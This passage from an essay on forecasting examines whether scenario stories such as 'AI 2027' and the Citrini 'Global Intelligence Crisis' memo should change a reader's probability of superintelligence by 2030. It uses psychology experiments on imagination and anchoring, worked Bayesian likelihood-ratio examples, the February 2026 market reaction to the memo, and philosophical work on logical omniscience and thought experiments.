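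The likelihood ratio makes the mistake clear. Suppose she thinks the straight-line trends in *AI 2027* have a 90% chance of appearing if superintelligence will arrive by 2030. If they also have an 80% chance of appearing when it won't arrive by then, the likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, and her estimate should rise from 10% to about 11%. To justify 25%, she would need a ratio of 3, so the trends could have only a 30% chance of appearing if superintelligence won't arrive by 2030. Someone who has temporarily assumed that the story is true has estimated the first probability but may never estimate the second.

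Koehler's mechanism and the availability heuristic often predict the same thing, and both may contribute. Availability explains the result for obscure symptoms somewhat more easily. People who struggled to imagine an inflamed liver had also tried to treat the illness as real, yet they ended up less convinced. A defender of Koehler's account could reply that these people had assumed the hypothesis and found that it fitted badly with what they knew.

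The two mechanisms suggest different remedies for a reader who suspects that a scenario has persuaded her more than it should. If the problem is vividness, she could reread the argument as a plain list of claims. If the problem is that she temporarily assumed the scenario was true, a plain list might not help, because she can assume a dull scenario is true as well. She would have to assume a different future and think it through in the same way.

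### When imagining changes little

What a person already knows can limit the effect. In *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) gave 32 young adults a list of 46 everyday events, such as visiting a museum or going for a bike ride. Each person picked five that could plausibly happen to them in the next month and five that did not fit their plans. They imagined each event three times, for 15 seconds once they had it in mind, and rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they believed it would happen.

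With repetition, the imagined events became more detailed and quicker to construct, but belief in them did not increase. Picturing a bike ride three times doesn't seem to make someone who can't ride a bike expect to take one. A second experiment used events that people were initially unsure about, and repetition did increase belief in those. The test compared belief in each event before and after repetition, so the result can't be due to two groups starting out with different beliefs.

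Many readers are probably uncertain whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030, so a scenario should influence them more than it would someone who already thinks it nearly certain or regards it as nonsense. But the experiment was about everyday events in people's own lives over a single month. Most people know very little about AI research compared with their own plans for the month, so a forecast about AI may sway them more easily.

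People can also imagine bad outcomes and then ignore them. Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) found that, when predicting how long a task would take, people focused on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones. This weakens any claim that thinking about a scenario is enough to make someone believe it more. It may also mean that readers of a story like *AI 2027* come to believe in the technical success but disregard the disaster at the end. The comparison is loose, because people have more control over their own tasks than over what AI companies do, and more reason to be hopeful about their own tasks.

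Not every finding about vividness has replicated. Hansen and Wänke (2010) reported that people find a statement more believable when it uses concrete language. Two later replications, one with 246 people on paper and one with 220 online, found effects of only about a tenth of a standard deviation. These were smaller than the original effect, and neither replication could rule out an effect of zero. The experiments tested factual statements, not forecasts, but a concrete detail such as the burrito in the opening pages of *AI 2027* may not make a forecast more persuasive by itself.

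### A number without a story

A scenario forecast also contains numbers, which can shift readers' estimates independently of the story. In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous describes surveys of more than 2,000 people that he conducted between January 1985 and May 1987. He asked some people whether the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% (99% in one version). Both groups then gave their own best estimate, as did a comparison group that had seen neither figure.

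People who saw 1% gave lower estimates than the comparison group, and those who saw 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which people start from a number they happen to see and don't move far enough away from it. How much respondents knew or worried about nuclear war seemed to make no difference. This matters for AI forecasts because many anchoring experiments ask about things few people care about, such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African, whereas most of Plous's respondents had already thought about nuclear war.

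*AI 2027* has a year in its title. A reader whose estimate moves earlier after she finishes it may have learned something from the argument or been caught up in the story, but she may also have started at 2027 and adjusted too little. Plous warns that discussing best-case or worst-case scenarios can have this effect. He suggests thinking of an equally extreme figure in the other direction before settling on an estimate. She might ask what she would have estimated after reading a document called *AI 2075*.

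### From imagining a future to reading about one

Most of these participants produced the images or explanations themselves, whereas a reader of *AI 2027* is given them, so the effect on the reader could be weaker. Sherman and colleagues found that imagining easy symptoms had a larger effect than reading about them. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found a similar difference outside the laboratory. They asked some householders to imagine themselves enjoying the benefits of cable television and only described the benefits to others. About 47% of those who imagined having it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who heard the description.

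The cable result is dramatic, but it may have little bearing on forecasting. Householders could make the imagined future happen by subscribing, and picturing an evening of films may have made them want to. The same researchers had people imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and those people then thought the event more likely to happen to them. That result is closer to forecasting, since people can't win a contest just by wanting to.

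Reading may have an effect too. Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently found that providing an explanation for an event makes people more confident in it. Fiction can also affect people's estimates of how common things are. Kitzmann and Mistele describe an experiment by Riddle (2010) in which students watched assigned television programmes. The experiment varied how vivid the violence was and how often students saw it. Students with the most exposure to vivid violence gave higher estimates of crime, even though the programmes were entertainment and weren't presented as data on crime.

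If actively imagining an outcome affects belief more than reading about it, the people who wrote *AI 2027* were the most exposed to this effect, through redrafting and tabletop exercises. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues found that just three rounds of imagining could increase belief in an uncertain event. The writers also checked their assumptions and heard objections as they worked, so we can't assume that the months of writing inflated their confidence. But a tabletop exercise is not an independent check on a scenario if everyone in the room has agreed to play as though its premises were true.

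Lifland's impression that *AI 2027* moved many readers is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Readers got test results, arguments, a date and a story at once, and also learned that a former OpenAI researcher took the danger seriously. Ashkinaze and colleagues used proper comparison groups in their story-writing experiments but did not ask for probabilities.

To separate these influences, researchers could give one group *AI 2027*, another a plain list of its facts and arguments, and a third an equally detailed story in which progress slows down. They would ask everyone for the probability of superintelligence by 2030 before reading, straight afterwards and again a week later. If readers of *AI 2027* raised their estimates more than readers of the list, the story would probably account for the difference. A version without the dates would help test for anchoring. If the slow story lowered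 estimates about as much as *AI 2027* raised them, that would suggest readers mostly believe whichever detailed future they read last.

### Explaining a different outcome

The best-tested remedy is to explain the opposite outcome as well. In several experiments, this reduced the effect of the original explanation. It also reduces overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. In a variant by Anderson, people explained both possible outcomes before seeing any of the evidence, and this also worked.

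Hirt and Markman wanted to know why. People might be averaging the two outcomes they had explained, or they might be so confused that they chose the middle of the scale. Or the exercise might make them realise the future was less predictable than they had thought, and so lead them to consider outcomes nobody had asked them to explain.

Averaging, confusion and considering other outcomes can all produce the same answer when a question has only two possible outcomes, so Hirt and Markman used questions with more than two. In their example, a pupil moves from special education into an ordinary class, and her results might improve, stay the same or get worse. Suppose one group explains an improvement and then no change, while another explains a decline and then no change. If people average, the group that explained an improvement should remain more optimistic. If they are confused, both groups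 should choose the midpoint and report little confidence. If they go on to consider other outcomes, the groups should agree and be fairly confident, but their answer can fall anywhere on the scale, depending on which outcome they find easiest to imagine.

In the first two experiments, explaining a second outcome removed the bias even when that outcome was not the opposite of the first. People also seemed to consider further alternatives without being told to. In a third experiment, the effect depended on how plausible people found the alternative.

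*AI 2027* has two endings, only one of which is a catastrophe, so reading both provides this remedy for the question of whether AI will kill nearly everyone. But both endings follow the same run-up, in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. For a question about AI in 2030, a reader needs to consider an alternative in which that very fast transition doesn't happen.

For that alternative, she could explain how AI might become very good at programming by 2028 while experiments continue to take months, so that superintelligence arrives in 2038. A plausible story like this should help her more than an outlandish one in which every government bans computers. Schwarz's experiment suggests she should also keep the exercise short. If she tries to list twelve ways progress could slow down and gets stuck after five, she may wrongly take her difficulty as a sign that progress won't slow down.

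### Whether the new estimate is worse

Hirt and Markman describe the effect of explanation as a bias, which seems fair for the participants in these experiments. Carroll's instructions determined which candidate a student imagined, regardless of the state of the race. A student was just as likely to be told to imagine a Carter victory whether Carter was going to win or lose, so the instruction had a likelihood ratio of 1. Students with the same information ended up with different probabilities only because their instructions differed.

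But Carter won the election, so if imagining his victory made some students more confident in him, their estimates moved closer to the actual outcome, though only by luck. One election is also a poor test of a probability. To find out whether imagining an outcome generally makes people less accurate, researchers would need to score many predictions against what happened and compare them with predictions by people who had not imagined the outcomes.

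A person's estimate may also be wrong before they imagine the outcome. During the coronavirus pandemic, Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues (2021) gave people facts about risk and had them imagine the consequences. *Pairing Facts with Imagined Consequences Improves Pandemic-Related Risk Perception*, cited in MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, reports that this combination improved people's judgements. Because they also received facts, the improvement doesn't show that a story alone would have been enough.

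A lack of imagination can distort an estimate. Kitzmann and Mistele cite the geographer Robert Kates, who observed in 1962 that flood managers seemed to treat the largest recent flood as the largest they had to worry about. They had trouble imagining one unlike any they had seen. A detailed story about a larger flood would have given them no new information about the river, but it might well have brought their estimates closer to the real risk.

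## What the existence of a convincing scenario tells the reader

A reader who already knew every fact in *AI 2027* still learns from it that some people tried to write a convincing story in which superintelligence arrives soon, and succeeded. The likelihood ratio of this observation depends on how likely such a team would be to succeed if the forecast is true and how likely if it is false.

Suppose a skilled team would convince her 90% of the time if the forecast is true and 80% of the time if it is false. These are the same chances as in the straight-line trends example, so finding the scenario convincing should raise her estimate only from 10% to about 11%.

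She would learn more from a failed attempt to write a convincing scenario. In 100 situations like hers, the team fails in 1 of the 10 where the forecast is true and in 18 of the 90 where it is false, so a failure should lower her estimate to about 5%.

A convincing scenario is weaker evidence when its writers are skilled. Perhaps a dull first draft would have had a 30% chance of convincing the reader if the forecast is true and a 10% chance if it is false. That ratio of 3 would justify raising her probability for the forecast from 10% to 25%. Scott Alexander's rewriting presumably raised both chances, and as both approach 100%, the ratio approaches 1, where being convinced is no evidence at all. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But a popular blogger and four forecasters could probably write a gripping story about superintelligence even if it wasn't coming.

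### Selected arguments

People usually read the scenario that everybody is talking about, not one chosen at random. Suppose 50 people write scenarios of fast AI progress, and each scenario has a 10% chance of convincing a reader if the forecast is true and a 5% chance if it is false. If she picks one at random and it convinces her, her estimate that the forecast is true should rise from 10% to 18%, because she was twice as likely to be convinced if it was true. If her friends pass on only the most convincing of the 50 and it convinces her, her estimate should rise only to about 11%, because the chance that at least one would convince her is 99.5% if the forecast is true and 92% if it is false.

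Writers also select what goes into a text. In his 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The buyer can't dismiss the stamp, but she knows the arguer would have kept quiet about any sign that the box was empty. Yudkowsky argues that she should take into account how the arguer chose what to mention, including what he left out.

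This can make a large difference. Suppose there are 20 independent measurements of AI progress. Each has a 50% chance of suggesting fast progress if superintelligence will arrive by 2030, and a 25% chance if it won't. The reader hears about five that suggest fast progress, and all five reports are true.

| How she came to hear of the five | Likelihood ratio | Her 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone drew five at random, and all five looked fast | 32 | 78% |
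| An advocate looked for five that were fast, and found them | 1.7 | 16% |
| An advocate told her about every one that looked fast | 0.07 | 0.8% |

In the last case, she can infer that the other 15 measurements looked slow. Kokotajlo and colleagues were trying to be accurate, so they are not much like the man selling the box. But a story still filters the evidence, because it follows only one course of events and its readers will remember the trends that fit the plot.

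Alexander described the reader's side of this problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), twelve years before he worked on *AI 2027*. He recalls being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history, then by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field he knew little about, feeling convinced was no guide to the truth. In Bayesian terms, false arguments convinced him about as often as true ones, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and he was better off keeping his prior.

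Alexander still trusted his own reasoning on most subjects, and was wary mainly of carefully constructed arguments in unfamiliar fields. The reader in the example follows AI closely, so she may judge *AI 2027* better than he could judge Velikovsky. She can roughly check her judgment by looking at which scenarios have convinced her before. If four incompatible ones have each done so in turn, she has been wrong at least three times.

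### Stories with other endings

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and gives stories no evidential weight. It argues that a story makes events seem probable because each follows from the last, but that this helps only if its logic matches how causes work in the world. One can always find another story that ends differently.

The post's example is a parable from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A king threatens to kill any alchemist who tries and fails to turn lead into gold, along with the alchemist's whole village, and many alchemists try anyway. The poster thought the gold stood for godlike AI, which nobody can build, and the threat for the bankruptcy of companies that had promised it. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for AI that shares human aims, and the threat for AI killing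 everyone.

Commenters disagreed, mostly about the word "evidence". The poster reserved it for high-quality studies that survive scrutiny. One critic replied that measurements such as METR's are evidence even if weak and open to dispute, and that peer-reviewed research is often messy too. The poster answered that a standard that loose would let a creationist cite the existence of life as "limited evidence" for a designer.

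If evidence is whatever makes a claim more probable, the critic is right that weak evidence counts. The creationist example doesn't seriously challenge this view, because the existence of life supports a designer only to the extent that life would have been less likely without one. A demanding standard of proof may be a sensible rule for spending public money, which was partly what the poster had in mind. But it is a poor rule for estimating probabilities, because it treats a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as if it were 1.

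The point about other endings is stronger, but it holds only if skilled writers can make either future about equally convincing. If the best story in which AI progress stalls is full of absurd coincidences, and the story of fast progress is not, that difference is some evidence for fast progress.

### The scenario as testimony

A scenario might also pass on the judgement of people who know more than the reader. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, is scathing about the story, but he grants that its authors have "chops" and are worth listening to. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and some people trust him more because of his earlier forecasts. The reader can reasonably trust his judgement without seeing everything he saw, just as a patient can believe a doctor without reading the scan.

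Suppose someone with the forecaster's knowledge would predict superintelligence by 2030 in 60% of the cases where it is coming by then and 30% of those where it is not. His prediction is then twice as likely if superintelligence is coming by 2030, so a reader who gave that a 10% chance should raise her estimate to 18%, even if his story contains no new facts.

But the story adds little to this kind of support. Kokotajlo could have conveyed the same judgement by giving his probability for each year. If the scenario changes the reader's beliefs more than those probabilities would have, his testimony doesn't justify the extra change. And if she already knew his views, she has already taken them into account and shouldn't count them again.

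The sentence might even be more accurate than the story. As Marcus points out, an appendix to *AI 2027* gives three forecasts, two by individuals and one by a team, for when AI will match the best human programmers. All three allow for a much later date, possibly beyond 2050, and only one gives as much as a 50% chance of it happening by 2027. The appendix is a better place than the story to look for the forecasters' opinion.

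Insiders are a selected group too. Many people have worked at AI companies, and those who leave and write alarming scenarios are probably more alarmed than their former colleagues. If a few such people would exist whether or not superintelligence was near, hearing from one of them is weak evidence that it is near. An anonymous survey of everyone who has done similar work would be much better evidence.

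A separate argument is that writing a scenario tests a forecast. If capable people spend months looking for a believable path from the present to superintelligence in 2027 and can't find one, that is evidence against the forecast. Something like this happened when the *AI 2027* team tried and failed to write a realistic good ending in which humanity had longer to make its AI safe. So if people do find a believable path, the forecast has passed a test it could have failed.

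How much this counts as evidence depends on how easily a bad forecast could also survive. Marcus complains that *AI 2027* never explains how its later AI systems come to exist. Agent-2 improves because data centres produce synthetic training data, meaning examples that AI systems generate. That works in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but nobody can check synthetic data about what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones. By Agent-3, he writes, the story has turned to politics, and readers learn about the system through the president's briefings.

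Marcus somewhat overstates this, since the story came with technical appendices. But he is right that fiction lets a writer get past a missing step. An engineer who can't get a design to work has to stop, while a novelist can move on to a scene in the White House. A technical plan that holds up after months of work is therefore better evidence than a story that holds up after the same effort.

### When agreeing details raise trust

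Added detail can't make a story more probable, but people often trust a witness more when the details fit together, and this can be reasonable. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann explain why in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their models, a witness is either reliable or answers more or less at random. Random answers seldom agree, so agreement suggests that the witnesses are reliable.

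Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects. Each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, in which case he names the culprit, and otherwise he names one of the ten at random. If one witness names the gardener, the probability that the gardener did it rises from 10% to 55%, and the witness is still 50% likely to be reliable. If a second witness independently names the gardener, the probability of guilt rises to 93%, and each witness is now about 85% likely to be reliable.

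This doesn't break the conjunction rule, which applies to one person with a given set of reports. Someone who has heard a detailed account may reasonably be more confident in all of it than someone who has heard only a fragment is in that fragment, because the extra detail can give the first person more reason to trust the source.

All this depends on the witnesses being independent. If the second witness overheard the first and copied him, they would agree whether or not the first was right, so the probability of guilt stays at 55%. When one author supplies every detail of a scenario, the details agree because the author made them agree. Many people contributed to *AI 2027*, but they were all working on one story, and they rewrote it until it was consistent.

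Details that the reader can check are more useful. If a scenario mentions an obscure fact about how companies make chips and she finds that it is correct, she has some reason to think the writers know about chips, because someone guessing would probably have got it wrong. She has much less reason to trust them about when superintelligence will arrive.

### The Citrini memo

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, a scenario better known by its headline, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Many journalists soon blamed it for a fall in the stock market. The scenario is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, by which time American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

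In the story, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut jobs. AI agents also shop around for consumers, which ruins businesses that depend on habit or on people's reluctance to compare prices. Software companies default on their loans. The losses spread to life insurers that had invested in those loans, and by the end investors are worried about $13 trillion of home mortgages.

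Citrini Research called its memo "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface and gave no probability for it. The last lines return to February 2026, when the feedback loops "have not begun". By that description, the memo is a planning scenario rather than a scenario forecast. But in the same closing passage, the firm says it is certain that some of these events won't happen and equally certain that machine intelligence will keep accelerating, so the memo mixes a hypothetical story with a confident prediction.

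Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) left the disclaimer out of its headline, which stated, with no "if", that the S&P 500 would drop 38% by June 2028. Someone who saw only that headline would have thought a research firm was predicting a crash.

The memo is weak testimony. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* reports that James Van Geelen, who runs the firm, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, wrote it. Both presumably know a good deal about markets, but they claim no private data. In the memo, a manager tells them how he negotiated a 30% discount on software, but that conversation is set in the summer of 2026, which was still in the future when they wrote it. They were also not neutral on the subject. In a post of 11 February, Citrini Research (2026) had told investors that money was moving out of software and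 into physical materials, and had recommended companies that would benefit.

The memo also makes a single source look like several independent ones. It contains invented news reports credited to Bloomberg, Reuters, the *Financial Times* and the ratings agency Moody's, with dates and exact figures. In these reports, ServiceNow's growth in new contracts slows from 23% to 14%, and Zendesk defaults on a $5 billion loan. Real reports from four organisations would support one another, but the same people made up all of these, so their agreement adds no support.

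The investor Michael Bloch soon showed how little the invented reports constrained the ending. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (Bloch, 2026) copies many of them almost word for word, but in its story unemployment is 3.1% and the S&P 500 has passed 12,000. In Citrini's version, a product manager who loses her $180,000 job at Salesforce ends up driving for Uber and earning $45,000, while in Bloch's she builds software for small medical practices and within eight months earns more than her old salary. ServiceNow's shares still fall 18%, but its customers spend the money they save on expanding.

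This illustrates well the Forum post's claim that there is always another story, but it doesn't show that the two endings are equally likely. Bloch's ending requires sacked professionals to start businesses very quickly and losses on software loans to stay at 3% or 4% of private lending, while Citrini Research's requires the losses to spread. Someone who knows about insurance regulation might have good grounds for choosing between them, but those grounds would come from that knowledge and not from how well either story reads.

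### Why shares fell

On the Monday after publication, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 800 points, or 1.7%. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) attributed the fall to the memo, though it also mentioned uncertainty about tariffs, and said the losses were concentrated in the sectors the memo described. The unsigned article *AI speculation drives market swings after research blog post* reported that DoorDash fell about 6.9% and American Express about 7.9%. Both companies do badly in the memo. The S&P 500 rebounded a day later.

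Some of the largest falls fit this account less well. In a passage about stocks named in the memo, *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reported that IBM fell 13% and that the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%. The memo names none of the four. Investors could have applied its argument to similar companies, or they could have been reacting to something else.

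Investors had been selling shares for weeks over fears about AI. Large American technology companies were down more than 5% by the fourth trading day of February, according to FTSE Russell figures published by Interactive Brokers. Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) had reported more selling on 13 February. In its 11 February post, Citrini Research itself had written that "the threat of a threat" was enough to bring down shares in highly priced software companies.

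Reporters differed on how much to blame the memo. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called it the primary reason for the selling in an already nervous market. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that this might be the first dip that a self-published work of fiction had partly caused.

The usual way to settle such a question is an event study, which compares each company's return on the day with the return expected from the whole market's movement. Nobody seems to have published one on the memo. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) examines 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks and finds that investors price some kinds of risk and not others, but its articles end in 2025. Even a good event study would have difficulty isolating the memo's effect, because the companies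 most exposed to its argument were also the most exposed to any other bad news about AI, so other news that day could have produced the same pattern.

If the memo did cause most of the fall, one explanation is that investors overreacted to a vivid story. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal that week, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarised its charge as ignorance of basic economics. Citadel argued that replacing office workers as fast as the memo describes would take so much computing power that the cost would become unsustainable, as the CHRO Association's *The blog post that rattled Wall Street* explains. The next day's rebound fits the overreaction explanation, but a rebound in the whole index could have had other causes.

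Another possibility is that investors had neglected a connection between public facts, and the memo pointed it out. Asset managers really had bought life insurers and invested policyholders' money in private loans. Many investors knew that, and many knew that AI was getting better at programming, but fewer may have asked how that progress could affect those loans. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a post by a reader with no background in finance, praised the memo for identifying an "extremely logical consequence" of AI agents. Professionals were more divided. Oninvest's *Feelings are not pleasant* reports that the investor Michael Burry called the memo brilliant, while many analysts and technology executives found it unrealistic.

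If share prices fell because investors learned of neglected facts, the companies with the relevant loans should have fallen furthest and stayed down. The reported figures are too incomplete to test this. American Express and DoorDash would suffer if the story came true, but neither is an asset manager that owns a life insurer. One day's prices also can't show whether investors had learned something lasting.

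Or investors may have been guessing at what other investors would do. An investor who thinks the memo is nonsense can still make money by selling before those who believe it. This can happen quickly. On 23 April 2013, the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely announced that an explosion at the White House had injured the president. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) puts the resulting fall at about 1% of the American market, or $130 billion, within a couple of minutes.

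Prices recovered about as quickly once people realised the report was false. Users had reposted it about 4,000 times in under a minute, and the paper argues that people and automated trading systems must have amplified the fall by reacting to one another.

The comparison is limited because anyone could check within minutes whether the White House had exploded, but nobody could check in February 2026 what unemployment would be in June 2028. Investors who sold because they expected others to sell had no obvious point to stop. Van Geelen seems not to have expected this reaction. GMT8 Press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026) quotes him as saying that he would not have released the memo for free if he had known it could move the market.

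The available evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and different investors probably had different reasons. But even if the whole fall happened because the memo made investors think its crisis was more likely, their beliefs changed only slightly. If the crisis would cut share prices by about a third, a rise of five percentage points in its probability would justify a fall of 1.7%. Investors could have raised their estimate from 2% to 7% and still thought the crisis very unlikely.

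The sell-off would count as a second opinion in the memo's favour only if the investors had reached their view independently. Those who sold because of the memo had read the same document as the reader, or a headline about it, and some may have sold without believing it.

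## Whether reasoning without new data can justify a changed probability

A reader who moved from 10% to 25% after reading *AI 2027* might accept that it gave her no new facts and little useful testimony, and still say that it helped her connect things she already knew. This is a serious defence, because people do learn things by thinking. However, she might say the same if the story had merely gripped her.

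### Logical omniscience

The textbook form of Bayes' theorem does not allow for learning by thought alone. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them can be led to accept a set of bets that will lose money however the world turns out. Probabilities that avoid this are called coherent. But a mathematical truth holds however the world turns out, so anyone who gives it a probability below 100% would accept a bet against it that is certain to lose. Coherence therefore seems to require a person to be certain of every mathematical truth and to see everything that follows from what she believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

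Nobody comes close to it. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Garber (1983) points out how strangely this standard treats ignorance. It permits someone not to know how many books the Library of Congress holds, but makes it irrational not to know the smallest prime number above one million. (It is 1,000,003.)

The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a solution in 1967. We can judge whether a bet is sure to lose by considering the possibilities that the bettor has not yet ruled out, instead of only those that logic allows. Someone who doesn't know whether a large number is prime can then treat both answers as possible until she checks.

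The statistician I. J. Good also allowed probabilities to change through thought alone. His standard example was chess. Both players can see the whole board, so a perfect reasoner would know how the game ends with best play. A real player's estimate of her chances changes as she thinks further ahead, even though she has no new data.

These proposals allow someone to revise a probability by reasoning alone, but they give little guidance on how much to change it. Garber observes that someone who discovers that A implies B can restore consistency by becoming more confident in B or less confident in A.

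### Learning that a theory explains a known fact

Science has the same problem, because scientists often support new theories with old facts, as the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity gave the right figure, and he counted this strongly in its favour. But astronomers were already sure of the figure. A fact that someone is certain of has a probability of 100% whether or not the theory is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. By the textbook rule, Mercury's drift could not support Einstein's theory at all, which Glymour called absurd.

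Garber replies that in 1915 Einstein learned that his equations implied Mercury's orbit, though he learned nothing new about Mercury itself. He had to calculate this, and the result could have disagreed with the observed orbit.

Garber treats "the theory implies the fact" as a claim with a probability of its own. To show that this can work, he gives an example in which the theory and the implication each start at 40%. In 100 cases, his numbers are:

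| | Theory implies the known fact | Theory does not imply it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory true | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Theory false | 10 | 50 | 60 |

If the calculation succeeds, the theory is true in 30 of the remaining 40 cases, so its probability rises from 40% to 75%. If it fails, the theory is true in 10 of the other 60, so its probability falls to about 17%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, is still 40%, so conservation of expected evidence holds for a calculation as it does for a measurement.

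Garber argues that a person can coherently be uncertain whether a theory implies a fact, even though the implication is a matter of logic. When working on one problem, she can treat "the theory implies the fact" as a single sentence whose truth she doesn't know, and ignore its inner structure. He thinks of Bayesian reasoning as a pocket calculator for particular problems, not as a robot that holds every scientific truth in one language.

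He also notes an exception. A theory gains nothing from fitting a fact if its author built it to fit that fact and knew from the start that it would. This matters a good deal for scenarios. Kokotajlo and colleagues extrapolated existing trends up to the end of 2026, so the early part of *AI 2027* gains no support from continuing those trends. It would be more impressive if a model of AI progress fitted only to test scores turned out to imply, say, how fast companies had been increasing their spending.

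Glymour agreed that discovering the connection is what counts, but he thought the interesting question was which kinds of connection make a fact relevant to a theory, and he found the rise in probability the least interesting part. He has a point, because the 75% comes from numbers that Garber chose for illustration, and Garber admits that he had not checked whether Einstein's case, or the others that Glymour raised, really went this way. The reader of a scenario likewise has to establish that the trends lead to superintelligence before such arithmetic can help her.

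### Prices on unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary market to explain what makes one probability better than another for a claim that someone has not yet worked out, if coherence allows almost any. The market has a share for every mathematical statement, worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's probabilities are her prices, so if she gives a statement 50%, anyone may buy its share from her or sell her one for 50 cents. She revises her prices each day as a computer proves more theorems.

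The market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits from it over time. For example, before anyone has computed a distant digit of pi, 10 cents is a sensible price for "this digit is a 7". If the reasoner kept pricing such statements at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling her shares, pay out $1 about one time in ten, and gain an average of 10 cents per share. To prevent this, her prices have to settle near 10 cents, even though each statement is already true or false.

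Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their algorithm learns patterns like this, often long before it has the resources to check the individual statements. Their later paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), describes logical inductors as outpacing the process that supplies their proofs. The algorithm also learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately.

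Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and a market that paid out only on proofs would price whether a proof exists rather than whether the statement is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction avoids this. It values a trader's shares for every way the statements could be true or false that is consistent with the proofs so far. Once there is a proof that P and Q are not both true, for instance, one share of P and one share of Q are together worth at most $1. As a result, the prices of a statement and its opposite add up to $1, even if neither is ever proved.

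This gives some support to the view that reasoning can justify a change of mind, but it doesn't help much with a particular forecast. The criterion only forbids unlimited profits over an unlimited time. A trader can still make a limited profit, so the prices on any given day, including today's, can be badly wrong. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. The digits of pi offer endless chances to notice and correct a bad price, but "superintelligence by 2030" is a single question with a deadline. We can't use the theorem to determine whether a reader who moved from 10% to 25% was right to do so.

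### Whether a story is an argument

Norton (2002), in *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism*, argues that thought experiments are ordinary arguments, vividly presented. Galileo's falling stones are a familiar example. Suppose heavy stones fall faster than light ones, and tie a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one, but the pair weighs more than either stone, so it should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone. This contradiction can be found without dropping any stones, and the argument can be restated in two lines of logic that don't mention them.

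Norton argues that a thought experiment can only transform what people already know and can't establish more than the argument it contains. He grants that picturesque details make it especially persuasive, but he treats this as irrelevant to where the knowledge comes from. If he is right, the reasoning in *AI 2027* would justify the same change in probability if it were written as a numbered list.

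The philosopher Tamar Gendler disagrees. *Suppositions in argumentative discussions* reports her view that people reach conclusions "quasi-observationally" through thought experiments, and that recasting thought experiments as arguments misrepresents this process. Her view has some merit. Someone asked how many windows her home has will probably picture the rooms and count the windows. This feels much more like looking than inferring, and she may not have been able to state the answer beforehand.

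The disagreement matters less for a forecast than it might seem. Picturing the rooms is useful to someone who has lived in them. Similarly, a reader of *AI 2027* who has sat on committees may learn something by picturing one that has to vote under pressure, even if she can't state it as premises. But she has never met a superintelligence, so her picture of one probably comes from films or from *AI 2027* itself.

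Another objection to Norton is that two people can disagree about how the same thought experiment turns out. There are then two arguments but only one thought experiment, so a thought experiment can't just be an argument. Michael Bloch's rewrite of the Citrini memo was a little like this, since he kept much of the set-up and reached the opposite ending. But this kind of disagreement is a good reason for a reader to write the argument out, because otherwise she may not know which one she has accepted.

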